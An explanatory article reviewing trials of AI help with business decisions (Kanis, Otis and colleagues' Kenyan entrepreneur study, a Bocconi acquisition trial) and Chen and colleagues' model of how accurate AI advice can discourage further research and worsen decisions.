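*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) used a decision with a known result instead of relying on raters. In the study, 348 people with experience of strategic decisions watched the pitch videos of two startups that had sought funding on Kickstarter in 2023. Vitaloop, which offered a bottle with a water filter, raised the money it wanted, delivered on time and later sold the bottle through other shops. Tidee, which offered a charging and storage unit for power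 sockets, did none of these things.

Participants listed the pros and cons of each startup and picked the one they thought would do better. Some had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes to evaluate each startup. The table shows what percentage of each group picked Vitaloop. The intervals are calculated from these percentages and the group sizes.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
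|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% | 4 points (−11 to 18) |
| Three minutes per startup | 54% | 65% | 11 points (−4 to 25) |

Neither difference is significant, but the intervals leave room for a large benefit.

AI had a much clearer effect on the analysis. Without a time limit, participants' lists covered an average of 9.4 categories, such as costs and market size, with AI and 4.1 without it. A reviewer scoring the procedure would probably have called this a big improvement. But participants with AI also felt more overloaded with information and felt less ownership of their lists, and those who used AI under the time limit felt the most rushed.

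The main weakness is that everyone judged the same pair of startups. If the chatbot had made water bottles sound especially appealing, more people would have picked Vitaloop without any improvement in their judgment. Testing whether AI helps people pick winners in general would require more pairs of startups, not more participants.

The researchers had also told the chatbot to use only information from the videos, so the trial tested whether AI helps people analyse a pitch, not whether it helps them investigate a company. AI systems may do better alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), they beat people at predicting how technology ventures would do, according to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*.

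A trial designed at Bocconi University, where Camuffo and colleagues work, comes closer to testing a large strategic decision. In it, at least 400 managers from medical technology and biotechnology judge whether a company should make a particular acquisition, with help from web search alone, ChatGPT or Aristotle. The researchers first planned to have experts rate the managers' reasoning, but later decided to score the managers' probabilities against how the real acquisition turns out over three years. The main result therefore can't be known before late 2028, and it will rest on a single acquisition.

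### Revenue and profit in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) measured how AI advice affected the real businesses of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, which ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés. A randomly chosen 322 entrepreneurs got a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 got a business training guide. Such guides rarely have any effect, but giving one to the control group meant that both groups received something.

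The entrepreneurs reported their revenue and profit in four surveys over the following two months, and the researchers combined the figures into one index. The assistant raised this index by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.06 to 0.16, so there was no clear average effect.

The average concealed a split that the researchers had planned in advance to look for. Among entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing better than the median, the index rose by 0.19 standard deviations. Among the rest it fell by 0.09. The two halves of the sample were about the same size, so these effects average out to

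(0.19 − 0.09) / 2 = 0.05

The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that weak performers did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant and that strong performers "may have benefited by over 15%". The harm is better established than the benefit. After Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several effects, the p-value was 0.02 for the weak performers and 0.09 for the strong ones. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* presents the 15% gain as a fact.

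Strong and weak performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which suggestions they followed. In the control group, 39% of weak performers mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their businesses, and the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Strong performers more often described changes that suited their particular business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts. The researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the results, so it is more tentative than the split between the two groups.

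### How the verdict depends on the yardstick

| | Camuffo and colleagues | Kanis and colleagues | Otis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 976 managers | 348 people with experience of strategic decisions | 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs |
| Decision | How to build a startup that cuts food waste | Which of two startups would do better | What to change in their own business |
| Yardstick | Ratings by experts and language models, and the managers' own confidence | Whether they picked the startup that succeeded | Self-reported revenue and profit |
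| Delay before measurement | None | None, since the result was already known | Up to about two months |
| Result | Experts saw a gain from GPT-4o and none from Aristotle | Broader analysis but no significant gain in correct picks | No clear average effect, with losses for weak performers and possible gains for strong ones |

Otis and colleagues would probably have missed their main finding if they had relied on expert ratings of the assistant's advice. Strong and weak performers received similar suggestions, so experts would have rated the advice to both groups similarly. Cutting prices can sound sensible to a reviewer who doesn't know the business, and the harm appears only if the owner cuts them and too few new customers come.

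Revenue and profit can mislead too. An owner pays for advertising at once but may gain customers over many months, so a survey after two months could count a good investment as a loss. A longer trial could show whether the weak performers caught up.

INSEAD's *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* found that people helped by a language model came up with more alternatives. When they also used the model to define the problem, their alternatives were less focused. An evaluator who only counted alternatives would have seen an improvement in both cases.

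*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a journal's special issue on AI and strategy, argues that AI will enter strategy where people can best measure its performance rather than where the reasoning is deepest. The trials are also biased toward decisions that are easy to measure. The Kenyan entrepreneurs' decisions were easy to measure because they were small and had quick effects, and many, such as offering a discount, were easy to reverse. Nobody has yet run a trial like these to measure whether AI improves decisions about starting a war or buying a rival firm.

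### When accurate advice makes a decision worse

AI advice can also change how much research people do themselves. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a decision-maker who receives advice, chooses how much further research to do, and then acts. Research has a cost that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. In the model, accurate advice can lower the quality of the final decision, even though the decision-maker is perfectly rational and knows exactly how reliable the advice is.

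Chen and colleagues use the example of a doctor choosing whether to treat a patient, but the same numbers can describe a company deciding whether to buy a smaller rival. The rival could have hidden debts, be modestly useful or own a breakthrough product. Suppose an AI system can tell with certainty whether the rival has a breakthrough product, but can't distinguish the other two cases. Not buying is worth zero. With the standard cost of research used in the example, the company would act as follows.

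| What the rival has | Probability | Value of buying | Chance of buying without AI | Chance of buying with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden debts | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |
| A modestly useful business | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% |
| A breakthrough product | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |

Without AI, the company does a lot of research because it might discover a breakthrough, and it also finds many of the modestly useful rivals. Its decisions are worth 0.36 on average. With AI, it buys every rival that has a breakthrough. When the AI system rules out a breakthrough, the company could gain at most 1, and hidden debts are twice as likely as a useful business. Further research is no longer worth the cost, so the company doesn't buy the rival. Its decisions are now worth only 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 on average, although the AI system was never wrong.

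The company's choice makes sense. Without AI, it was left with a net value of 0.12 after research costs of 0.24. With AI, it gets 0.30 without doing any research. But a government or board of directors may care much more about the quality of a major decision than about the staff time spent on it.

Chen and colleagues also identify when this can happen. Let G(belief) be the average value of the final decision for someone who starts from that belief and does as much research as seems worthwhile. The effect of advice on decision quality is then

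average of G(belief after the advice) − G(belief before the advice)

which in the example is (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0) − 0.36 = −0.06. They prove that accurate advice can never lower decision quality on average if G is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. If G is not convex, some accurate advice will do harm.

In this model, G is always convex when there are only two possibilities, whatever the options are worth. Advice can then only make one possibility more likely and the other less likely. With three or more possibilities, advice can settle one question and make another no longer worth investigating. A trial about which of two startups did better has only two possible answers, so it might never reveal this kind of harm. A president deciding whether to intervene in a war faces far more than two possibilities.

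Chen and colleagues show that whenever harmful advice exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers decision quality and then raises it. In the acquisition example, an AI system that could also detect hidden debts would raise the average value to 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.60.

### Recording what people look up

The model shows that this harm is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens. To measure that, researchers would have to record what trial participants look up as well as what they decide. If a trial of the acquisition example recorded only decisions, researchers would find that AI help made the decisions worse, and they might wrongly conclude that the AI system was inaccurate or that managers trusted it too much. With a log of the documents each manager opened, they would see that managers with AI had stopped checking the rival's accounts.

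Existing trials have recorded only part of this. Camuffo and colleagues analysed 1,273 messages to the two AI systems and recommend that organisations monitor how people search for information and divide their time. Otis and colleagues have 4,810 messages from entrepreneurs to the assistant, but these can't show what the entrepreneurs stopped asking suppliers or friends. Kanis and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, so their trial couldn't measure whether AI discouraged research.

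A trial could test whether early AI advice discourages useful research. Half the participants would get the advice before doing their own research, and the other half would get the same advice afterwards. If the second group researched more and made better decisions, the early advice probably had that effect. The researchers would have to avoid telling the second group that advice was coming, because people who expect advice may do less research.
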